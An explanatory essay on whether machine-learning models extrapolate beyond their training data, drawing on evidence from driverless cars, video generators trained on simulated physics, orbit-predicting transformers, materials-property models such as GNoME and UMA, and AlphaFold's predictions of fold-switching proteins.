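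If situation i arises once in mᵢ miles and the car fails in a fraction fᵢ of cases, the expected number of failures per mile is the sum of fᵢ/mᵢ over all situations. Simulation makes fᵢ easy to estimate. If a situation arises once in 50 million miles and the simulated car fails in it one time in ten, it should cause one failure in 500 million miles. But mᵢ has to be measured on real roads, and the sum omits any situation that nobody has thought of. The estimate of fᵢ also depends on whether the simulated people behave like real ones.

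A simulated school bus stop could have exposed the August 2025 fault before release, if the scene ran long enough for the car to start moving again. But a 30-second simulation of a single car could not have shown a queue of requests from a whole fleet.

### What the fleet's record supports

Those who think more driving data is enough can point to 270 million driverless miles. Every trip differs in detail from every recorded one, yet the cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The known failures led to citations and traffic jams more often than to injuries, and Waymo corrected some of them within weeks. On this view, developers add the new situations a fleet encounters to the data, so that handling similar situations later requires interpolation instead of extrapolation.

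Sceptics reply that the company chooses which cases its cars face. Waymo's system is Level 4, meaning that it drives without human intervention only in set areas or conditions. About 90 percent of the miles in its March figures came from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeways in only five of its 13 service areas. The networks in the scaling study received the road layout as line segments, so they did not have to work it out from camera images. When the software is unsure, a person may supply the answer.

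The sceptics are right that the crash figures do not show how the cars would do without these supports, but a taxi service can keep them. A car can stop, ask for help or stay off a road, much as Kang and colleagues' networks learned to abstain on unfamiliar images. A company can turn down the cases its data do not cover and still run a useful service, whereas a chemist looking for an unknown material has to pursue such cases. Abstaining causes problems on the road too, as in San Francisco, where the waiting cars helped to block the streets.

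## Do models trained on simulated physics learn the laws behind it?

A simulator contains only what its programmers put into it, which is a drawback for driving software but makes it the cleanest place to test extrapolation. The researchers choose the law, so they know the right answer for every case, however far from the training examples. They can generate as many examples as they like, so a shortage of data cannot explain a failure. They also choose what the training set leaves out, so excluded cases cannot slip in unnoticed, the way drawings did in CLIP's web images.

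Video generators are an obvious subject for such a test, because OpenAI presented its Sora model in 2024 as a step towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether a generator can learn the laws of motion from videos alone. (The Kang whose networks drifted towards a constant guess is a different researcher.)

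### Moving balls

The simulated videos showed coloured balls in a two-dimensional world. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The training balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 units and speeds between 1 and 4 units per second. For the out-of-distribution test, Kang and colleagues used radii as small as 0.3 or as large as 2, and speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6.

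The generator had two parts. One network, pretrained on ordinary pictures and video, compressed each clip into fewer numbers. The other, a diffusion model, learned to turn random noise into the compressed form of a clip that continues three given frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed. Compressing and rebuilding the true videos added almost no error, so any failure had to come from the diffusion model. Kang and colleagues trained that model from scratch in three main sizes, with 22.5 million to 310 million parameters, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each kind of motion.

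To score a video, a program located each ball from its coloured pixels, calculated its speed and compared that with the simulator's record. Even the simulator's own videos had an error of about 0.01 by this method, so no model could be expected to do better. The table gives the errors for a ball rolling at constant speed.

| Model | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
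| True videos | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 89.5 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, pretrained on internet video | 0.051 | 0.908 |

Inside the training range, more data and larger networks steadily reduced the error, almost to the minimum. Outside it, the error showed no trend. The 89.5-million-parameter network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a network with 456 million parameters did no better. The errors for collisions and falling balls were also at least about ten times higher outside the range than inside it. For collisions, Kang and colleagues also gave the network the balls' starting state as numbers or as a written description. The errors outside the range became slightly worse with the numbers and much worse with the text.

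### New combinations of familiar objects

A harder test used a simulated world in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene held a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. The models trained on up to 60 sets, with 100,000 videos of each, and ten sets were kept for testing. Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

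| Sets of objects in training | Videos judged abnormal, familiar sets | Videos judged abnormal, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Network size also mattered, since a smaller network trained on all 60 sets still produced abnormal videos for 24 percent of the new scenes. Kang and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of videos. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of video count, because the six sets came with 600,000 videos and the 60 sets with 6 million.

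The judges also applied a looser standard than the program that measured speeds. Kang and colleagues told them to go by first impressions, and some videos looked plausible even though they differed from the simulator's output. A few of these differences were unavoidable. If a ball is one pixel narrower than a gap, for example, the picture may not show whether it will fit through.

### Copying the nearest training case

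The generator's output for an unfamiliar input depends on the nearby training examples. In one experiment, the training speeds ran from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, with nothing in between. Given a ball at a middle speed, the generator tended to speed it up or slow it down to match one of the two groups, although no force was acting on it. All the missing speeds lie inside the convex hull of the training speeds, so this was a failure of coverage. The generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly when the gap was smaller, or when Kang and colleagues put some of the middle speeds back without increasing the total number of videos.

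For collisions, the training data left out whole blocks of combinations of the two balls' starting speeds. The error stayed low inside a block if training data surrounded it, but rose sharply beyond the outer edge of the data. The blocks were probably easier than the gap partly because each speed in a block still appeared in training, paired with other speeds, so the generator only had to handle a new combination.

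The clearest evidence of copying comes from tests with balls slower than any in training. A video generator trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4 made slow balls move too fast. When the training videos included motion in both directions, it sometimes made a slow ball turn round midway. Kang and colleagues suggest this happened because the closest match it had was a training video of a ball moving the other way.

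They then looked at which features decide the match. They trained a generator on red balls and blue squares and tested it with blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour but changed its shape, so a blue ball became a blue square. Similar tests of other pairs of features ranked colour as the most influential, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, after training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the generator kept a slow blue ball blue but made it much faster. The ranking of size above speed is less certain, because the generator usually preserved both and favoured size only slightly when the values were extreme.

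Kang and colleagues think the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring an object changes nearly every pixel in it, while turning a square into a ball changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels, and colour no longer always took priority. This would explain why the generator picks matches that make no physical sense, since similarity in pixels does not correspond to similarity in speed or mass.

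A generator that copies its training examples can still combine them in new ways. One trained on examples of a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and of a red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still, could show both moving at once. But when no red ball had bounced in training, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

### Planetary orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his more general law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned the law.

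They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of up to ten planets around a star. It chose each coordinate from a fixed list of 7,000 values, much as a language model chooses the next word. It predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

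Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small dataset) to predict the gravitational force on a planet. It did poorly even on our own solar system. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's answers on a larger set of simulated systems. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of the answers, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include the distance.

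As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities and had it estimate each force from the two most similar known cases. The formula search found Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples, so the task was feasible. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the search returns a formula even when the transformer's answers are erratic, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the transformer lacks Newton's law than that it has five other laws.

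### Probing for inductive bias

Vafa and colleagues also built a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A network trained on very few examples has to fill in the rest from its own assumptions, so its guesses reveal those assumptions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives Vafa's example of a frog that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. If the frog starts on the first pad, the calls "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second, so anyone who knows how the pads work will treat the two sequences alike. The probe tests whether a network does the same, in four steps.

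1. The researchers choose a description of the world, called the state. For the frog, it is the current pad. For an orbit, it is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They make many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. For instance, they label each pad 0 or 1 at random.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. They check whether the copies give the same answer for sequences that end in the same state, and different answers for sequences that end in different states.

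With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 on treating the same state alike and 0.68 on telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet every network tested always predicted a legal next move. For orbits, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

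Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that the networks instead learn what helps them predict the next step. Networks trained on the game were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that still had the correct set of legal moves. Its original training had only required it to predict the next move, which it could do without knowing the whole board.

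### Did the probe miss the law?

One objection is that the probe tests for only one description, chosen in advance. A low score shows that the network doesn't use that description, but it may use another that works equally well for its task. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so no network could work out that mass, or the force that depends on it, from the planet's positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the force experiment by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so only the effect of distance remained to be found. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and ran the probe again with two known answers per orbit. The transformer still scored poorly, and the formula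 search gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values started as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from data which values are close together. The best linear estimate of position from its internal values accounted for only 86 percent of the variation, which is too imprecise to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added a little noise to past positions during training to keep small errors from building up.

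With those changes, the network predicted orbits more accurately but still did not consistently learn Newton's law. When it could use 100 past positions, its internal values matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model. When it could use only the last two positions, its internal values matched the force better than the ellipse, accounting for 99.9 percent of the variation in the force.

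The restriction to two positions does much of the work. If a planet is at r₁ and then at r₂, and the interval t between observations is short, the next position is approximately

r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ + a t²,

where a is the planet's acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is proportional to the force per unit of mass. A network that has only r₁ and r₂ therefore can't predict accurately without calculating something very close to the force. Liu and colleagues did not give the network Newton's law, but they did tell it how much of the past the law depends on. They also used a star of fixed mass, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass, as Newton's law requires. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravitation with a network that already had Newton's laws of motion built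 in.

The Keplerian version predicted positions better, particularly far ahead, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour the ellipse over the force. The ellipse is adequate for a planet circling one star but fails when other forces act, for example if a second star passes nearby or a spacecraft fires its engine. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based version to handle such changes better, but they did not test this.

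### Newer and larger models

A video generator that produces poor output may still have learned something about physics. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators backwards on videos of possible and impossible events, then trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal values. For the best generator, the classifier identified the impossible events with about 81 percent accuracy. On the compressed videos that the generators receive as input, it did no better than chance, so the information must have come from the generators' own processing. But the generators may not rely on the information that a classifier can find in them, and recognising an impossible event is easier than calculating a correct path.

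Tests of video generators' output show weaknesses similar to those of the small models. According to *Apple-π* (2026), video models do better on scenes with a single law, such as gravity or conservation of momentum, than on scenes where the outcome of one law sets the starting conditions for another. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Scores depend heavily on the test. In *Phantom* (2026), general-purpose generators scored between 18 and 32 for physical common sense on one benchmark and between 54 and 69 on its successor.

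Changing the design helped more than adding data did. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a video model that measures an object's position, speed and acceleration from the first three frames. The network predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic calculates the rest. On five kinds of simulated motion, the model's average position error rose from 0.044 inside the training range to 0.057 outside it, while an ordinary diffusion model's rose from 0.069 to 0.369. After training only on red balls moving right, the new model could correctly predict the motion of a blue square moving left.

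For a rolling or falling ball, the acceleration never changes, so the network only has to output zero for the arithmetic to give the right answer. Collisions are a better test of what the network learned because the acceleration changes abruptly. After a collision, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.104, while the diffusion model's rose from 0.070 to 0.333. Li and colleagues tested only simple objects in simulated scenes and left more complex scenes to future work.

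It is harder to say what this implies for much larger models. Kang and colleagues showed that adding a hundred times more videos of balls at speeds between 1 and 4 does not teach a network to handle a speed of 6, and there is no reason in the theory of extrapolation to expect that it would. But a model trained on billions of varied clips has probably seen balls at many speeds, so a fast ball may not require it to extrapolate. Kang and colleagues trained from scratch because they could not have known what a pretrained model had already seen. Their one test of a pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, is weak evidence. Its error inside the training range was more than three times that of the network trained from scratch, so it had probably not adapted well to such simple scenes.

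The Vafa group's use of the term "foundation model" met a similar objection. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the term normally means a large model trained on a very broad range of data, which excludes a network trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five orbits, they gave the model 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without telling it that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the missing values.

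Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text, and with it, one of the ten values would have been enough to calculate the others. So the models failed to recognise where a law from their training text applied, which is a different problem from failing to discover it. The experiment was small, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

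## Do materials models improve on unfamiliar compounds as data grow?

Materials researchers, like those who simulate balls and planets, can generate as many training examples as their computing resources allow. The examples come from approximate quantum calculations, mostly density functional theory (DFT), which calculate a crystal's energy from its atoms and their positions. This energy measures how strongly the atoms hold together. Networks trained on many such results can then estimate the energy of a new compound with far less computation.

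Models usually predict formation energy, which is a compound's energy relative to its separate elements, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A lower value means a more stable compound, but the compound must also have a lower energy than every mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. Suppose A₃B has an energy of −0.30 and AB₃ has −0.20. Equal numbers of atoms from each give the composition AB at −0.25. A new compound AB at −0.28 is stable by 0.03 eV per atom, and a model that predicts −0.24 would wrongly classify it as unstable. Materials scientists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy mixtures the convex hull, though "stability hull" is a clearer name because the boundary is made of energies, not training data.

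### GNoME

The best-known search of this kind used GNoME, a set of networks from Google DeepMind that treat a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started with about 69,000 materials and ran six rounds. In each round, they generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or arranging atoms at random, kept those that the networks predicted to be stable, checked them with DFT and added the results to the training data. For candidates with a known structure, the share that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent.

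The search produced 2.2 million structures that were stable by the standards of earlier databases. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the updated stability hull, which had previously held about 48,000 crystals. Merchant and colleagues reported that the networks' error fell as a power law as data grew, and pointed out that materials scientists, unlike developers of language or image models, can keep generating data. They also described an "emergent" ability to generalize, in which the networks made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements after training on crystals with at most four.

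The rising success rate is weak evidence about extrapolation, because every round added examples from the region being searched to the training data. The result for compounds with five or more elements is more interesting, and other researchers later tested it directly.

### How many of the compounds were new

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Their main objection concerned similar elements. In one GNoME entry, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions in the crystal, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a real sample the two would almost certainly mix at random, because heat favours disorder. DFT describes a crystal at absolute zero, so it leaves out this effect. Without the artificial ordering, the entry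 is a variant of a known compound.

Such ordering makes a crystal less symmetric, and GNoME's database has far too many structures of low symmetry. Its four most common symmetry types, which make up about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the main database of experimental crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1 percent of structures. Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, also attribute the excess to artificial ordering.

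Cheetham and Seshadri checked ten entries at random and found that each was closely related to a crystal already known from experiment. They also found that more than 41,000 entries, about 11 percent of the total, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. In its favour, experimenters working independently had already made 736 of the structures, but nobody counted the failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

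In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together and identified the products by X-ray diffraction. Eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition, but three of those were already in the literature. Only three were new compounds by a strict standard. Ten targets formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal.

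Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the stability hull in one database and had structures that calculations showed would not distort spontaneously. All eight successes were among these eleven. Di Gianluca and colleagues found these filters by studying the same 34 compounds, so they may work less well on new ones. An earlier group they cite searched a single well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted.

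Arguments over disorder also changed the published results of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none were new. The developers later corrected the count to 36 of 57, including partly disordered products, and explained that "new" meant new to the laboratory's prediction software.

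These failures come partly from the training labels, which leave out temperature. More labels of the same kind would not fix this. Even a network that reproduced DFT energies perfectly could choose compounds that will not form, so the failures do not show that the networks predict those energies badly for unfamiliar compounds.

### Leaving out an element

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of how well models handle unfamiliar compounds. In each test they removed one group of compounds from the training data and used it as the test set. A group could be every compound containing a certain element, every compound containing any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain type of symmetry. They used three databases, each with 76,000 to a million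 entries, and five kinds of model, from decision trees to a language model that reads descriptions of crystals.

They scored predictions with R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the test average).

A perfect model scores 1. Always guessing the average of the test values scores 0, and a model can do worse than that.

Most of the tests were surprisingly easy. On one database, a graph network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85 percent of the left-out elements, and a much simpler tree model did for 68 percent. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 for every left-out symmetry type. A slight stretch changes a cubic crystal's symmetry type but hardly moves its atoms, so removing every cubic crystal still leaves near-copies in the training data.

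The models could handle a missing element because most of them received each element as a set of properties, such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons. These properties place a missing element between others that the model has learned about. The language model received each element's name as text, with no built-in link to similar elements, and it did worst in most of these tests. Small datasets were enough when the elements were suitably described. Tree models trained on about 1,200 compounds of six neighbouring metals, from chromium to copper, scored 0.87 to 0.93 on whichever metal was missing.

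Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. Predictions for hydrogen and fluorine compounds were worse than guessing the average. Every model mostly overestimated the energies, so ALIGNN could still rank oxygen compounds well and hydrogen compounds moderately well. A second model trained to correct the errors relied mainly on the compounds' chemical composition, which suggests that unusual chemistry caused more of the difficulty than unusual structures did.

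### Finding the edge of the data

To explain why some tests were easy, Li and colleagues looked at where the test compounds lay in the model's representation, the list of numbers the network computes from each crystal before predicting its energy. Their method has four steps.

1. Train the model without the left-out group, then compute the representation of every compound. For tree models, use the input descriptions instead.
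2. Flatten these long lists of numbers into a two-dimensional map with a program called UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together.
3. Centre a small smooth hill on each training compound and average the hills, which gives the density of training data at every point of the map.
4. Count a test compound as covered if the density at its position is above 0.001.

| Left out of training | Share of test compounds that the training data still cover |
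|---|---|
| Compounds containing an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Compounds with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium compounds | 76% |
| Oxygen compounds | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | 13% |

The map also separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test. Oxygen compounds in covered regions had an R² above 0.9, and the others were close to 0. GNoME's result for compounds with five or more elements looks like interpolation, since 92 percent of them lie in covered regions. ALIGNN's error on these compounds was lower than on ordinary test cases, and it fell smoothly as data grew, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies.

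This method avoids the circular definition of coverage by setting the boundary from the positions of the training compounds instead of the errors. It still depends on a chosen threshold, 0.001, and loses information by reducing a long list of numbers to two. A network may also place a chemically strange compound among familiar ones if it never had to tell them apart in training. Li and colleagues found that error fell on average as density rose, but many individual compounds didn't follow the trend.

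Removing a named category of compounds from the training data is therefore not enough to test a model on unfamiliar compounds. The test set should consist of compounds from regions with little training data, or the results should at least report covered and uncovered compounds separately. Users also need to know how well the training data covers the compound in each prediction. A program could show how much training data lies nearby, or compare several separately trained networks and warn when they disagree, as GNoME's ensembles did. Such a warning would have missed the worst cases here, though, because all five kinds of model made the same mistake about hydrogen and fluorine.

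### More data, larger errors

Li and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. As it grew, the error fell steadily on compounds like those in training, and it also fell on compounds with five or more elements. For the difficult groups, more data could increase the error. When they left out fluorine, the error on fluorine compounds only rose as the training set grew from 100 compounds to 100,000. When they left out hydrogen, the error on hydrogen compounds fell at first and then rose. On the largest database, going from about 10,000 training compounds to about a million raised the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold.

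The theory of coverage explains why an error might stop falling, but not why it would rise. In the hydrogen test, a network trained on 1 percent of the data made errors centred on zero. With more data, the errors spread out and moved towards overestimates. The network plausibly learned increasingly specific rules for compounds without hydrogen, then applied them to hydrogen compounds, where they do not hold. Li and colleagues describe the rise in error as overfitting to the training domain and leave its cause to future work. They had tuned the models for ordinary accuracy, and different settings might have reduced the rise, but models of several kinds showed it on all three databases.

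This supports Anandkumar's claim that more examples of known things do not help with truly unfamiliar ones, but it also shows that few of the held-out groups were truly unfamiliar. Many compounds that nobody has made are probably more like the five-element crystals, where more data does help, than like hydrogen compounds for a model trained without any.

Extra data can become more valuable as a dataset grows. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, computed how 201,361 metals respond to light of different frequencies and trained networks on random subsets of 2,500 to 160,000 of them. With small datasets, the error shrank in proportion to about n^(−0.15) to n^(−0.18), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it took roughly 50 to 100 times as much data. Somewhere between 27,000 and 52,000 examples, the error began to fall faster,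 in proportion to n^(−0.38) to n^(−0.42), and halving it took only five or six times as much data.

Extending the curve from the first 20,000 examples would have led to a serious underestimate of the benefit of collecting more. The steeper curve appeared only in networks with enough parameters, while the curves for the smallest ones levelled off. Großmann and colleagues suggest that networks learn only broad trends from a small dataset and need a large one to learn the details. The subsets were random, so these results concern interpolation.

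### Separating the features from the prediction

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) tried another approach to unfamiliar compounds in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*. They froze the parameters of three networks pretrained on molecules sticking to surfaces and trained only a simple regression on the new task, using the numbers that the networks computed from each crystal as inputs. They argue that training a whole network on a narrow range of energies ties its internal features to that range.

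In one test, models were trained on alloys from the 2018 version of a database, with formation energies up to 1.575 eV per atom, and tested on alloys from the 2021 version, with energies up to 4.416 eV per atom. The table gives the root-mean-square error in eV per atom.

| Method | Energies inside the training range | Energies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained networks with a simple regression | 0.151 | 0.881 |
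| Standard hand-designed features with the same kind of regression | 0.240 | 2.262 |
| A pretrained network with all its parameters retrained | 0.332 | 2.778 |

The retrained network's predictions stayed close to the training range, much like the constant predictions of Kang, Setlur and colleagues' networks. The frozen features cut the error above the range by 68 percent, and the second row shows that the simple regression did not achieve this without them. But 0.881 is still almost six times the error inside the range, and far larger than the margins that decide whether a compound is stable. A model with that error can tell a very unstable alloy from a moderately unstable one, which is less useful to someone looking for new materials.

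A second test, closer to that goal, used 9,024 layered compounds, in which atoms of one element sit between the sheets of a host crystal. The training compounds had energies from −1.7 to 0.1 eV per atom, and each test compound was either more stable or less stable than all of them. The error was 0.205 for the frozen features and 0.378 for the retrained network. The errors were closer, at 0.099 and 0.120, when the test compounds had host crystals absent from training.

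Errors were unusually large for compounds with either of two unfamiliar hosts. One host was a sheet of yttrium and oxygen, and few other compounds in the dataset contained yttrium. The other was graphite. Carbon was common in the data, but graphite was the only host without an electric charge, and its electrons spread across the whole sheet instead of staying near particular atoms. Sugiura and Mizoguchi conclude that their method works for new compounds that continue a trend in the data but fails for those with a different kind of chemistry.

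That distinction is sensible, but they drew it after seeing which compounds failed, so it still needs to be tested by predicting a failure in advance. Their remedy is to add examples of the missing chemistry to the training set, which turns the problem back into interpolation. This can work. Lithium was absent from the pretraining data but common in the layered compounds, and the predictions for it were accurate.

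### Hundreds of millions of structures

Some groups hope to make unfamiliar chemistry rare by running calculations on far more structures. OMat24, a 2024 dataset, has more than 110 million crystal structures. Meta combined it with collections of molecules and catalysts to train *UMA* (2025) on half a billion structures. UMA is a family of interatomic potentials, models that predict the forces on atoms so that a computer can simulate how they move. According to Meta, a single UMA model can match or beat specialized ones in several fields without further training.

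Much of this data may be repetitive. Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms that Matter*, trained potentials on less than 1 percent of OMat24 and compared them with one trained on the whole dataset. They chose the small sets at random, by sampling from every group of similar structures, or by finding a compact set that includes every reasonably common arrangement of neighbours around an atom. On ordinary crystals, a hundred times more data reduced the average force error only from about 0.150 to 0.126 eV per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre), because OMat24 contains many versions of the same crystals with their atoms slightly displaced.

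They also tested the models under conditions the dataset does not cover. In one test, the simulated temperature rose to 3,000 kelvin and the pressure to 500 gigapascals, about five million times atmospheric pressure. In another, the models calculated the energy a lithium atom needs to hop into a neighbouring gap, although OMat24 has no crystals with such gaps.

| Test | All of OMat24 | 1% at random | 1% by groups | 1% by arrangements |
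|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations that broke down under heat and pressure | 39% | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| Average error for lithium hops (eV) | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.124 |
| Median error for lithium hops (eV) | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.050 |

The model trained on all the data had the smallest error on a typical lithium hop, but it made a few very large mistakes and was the least stable under extreme conditions. It did best on sheets, chains and separate molecules, which OMat24 also lacks, so extra data helped with these unfamiliar structures but not with extreme conditions. The full-data result comes from a single trained model, and results from the four random subsets varied considerably on the lithium test, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap in stability between the random and the selected sets is larger, and suggests that the variety of the data matters more than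 the quantity.

Chorna, Malosso and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*, found the same unevenness across nearly all open data. They pooled 1.7 billion structures from more than a thousand sources and picked about 17 million representatives. They repeatedly added the structure farthest from those already chosen, so the selection reached the edges of the data. They then assigned every structure to its nearest representative. Half of the structures went to just 117 of the 17 million, and 115 million went to a single organic molecule.

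To see how this affects a model, Chorna and colleagues trained potentials on up to 20,000 structures, taken either at random or from the top of their list, which gave a more varied set. Random training gave low errors where the data are dense and very large errors at the edges. Training on the varied set gave much more even errors, and the largest were up to ten times smaller, though random training did about as well or better on typical structures. The group also released a tool that places a new structure on a map of the collection, so a user can see whether similar ones exist before trusting a prediction.

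Selecting data cannot add chemistry that no one has computed, as Chorna and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes more accurate calculations practical. Most large datasets use a fast version of DFT because more accurate methods would take too much computing time for 100 million structures. Moerman and colleagues propose applying those methods to the informative 1 percent, which would reduce the errors in the energies. The calculations still would not predict whether terbium and samarium will mix in the furnace unless they also included disordered crystals and the effects of heat.

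## Can protein structure models predict unfamiliar proteins and drug molecules?

AlphaFold is the usual counterexample to the claim that data-driven models cannot take science beyond known cases. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, learned from proteins whose shapes were already known to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. Whether that refutes Anandkumar's argument depends on how unfamiliar a new protein is to the model.

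### What AlphaFold draws on

AlphaFold2 trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971 that now holds more than 200,000 structures. For each prediction it also uses a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the protein's sequence with those of its known relatives. Suppose positions 30 and 75 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge would make them repel each other, so it tends to survive only if another mutation reverses the other charge. Across thousands of relatives the two positions change together, which is evidence that they are close together in the folded protein.

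Evolution mostly modifies existing proteins, so a new protein usually folds like an old one, and standard classifications sort the known structures into only one or two thousand folds. A sceptic can therefore describe AlphaFold as interpolating between known folds, with dense coverage of a limited range. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaFold2 with good predictions even for difficult proteins that have no related structure in the archive, thanks to signals from billions of sequences. In those cases the alignment contains familiar patterns even though the shape is unfamiliar. The sine network that received sin x and cos x had a similar advantage, because its inputs made a new case resemble its training examples.

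### Proteins with few relatives or two shapes

If predictions depend this heavily on alignments, proteins with few known relatives should be harder to predict. Škrinjar and colleagues report poorer results on these "orphan" proteins, and *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* warns that alignments with fewer than 30 sequences may give less accurate models. An orphan with an unknown fold is about as far outside AlphaFold's coverage as a natural protein can be. But many orphans may have common folds, so poor accuracy on orphans in general isn't a clean measure of extrapolation.

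Fold-switching proteins give a more controlled test. They change part of their structure completely, so one sequence has two correct shapes. AlphaFold usually predicts one of them well and misses the other. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3. AlphaFold succeeded on 35 percent of the fold switchers that were probably in its training data and on one of seven that were not.

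Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, then tested whether AlphaFold2's successes came from memory. They used CFold, a version of the same network trained on fewer structures, to predict the second shapes of eight fold switchers. CFold predicted only one of the shapes missing from its training data accurately and with high confidence. Because the sequences and their relatives were still available and only the second shape was new, the test is good evidence of memorisation but weaker evidence about new proteins with a single shape.

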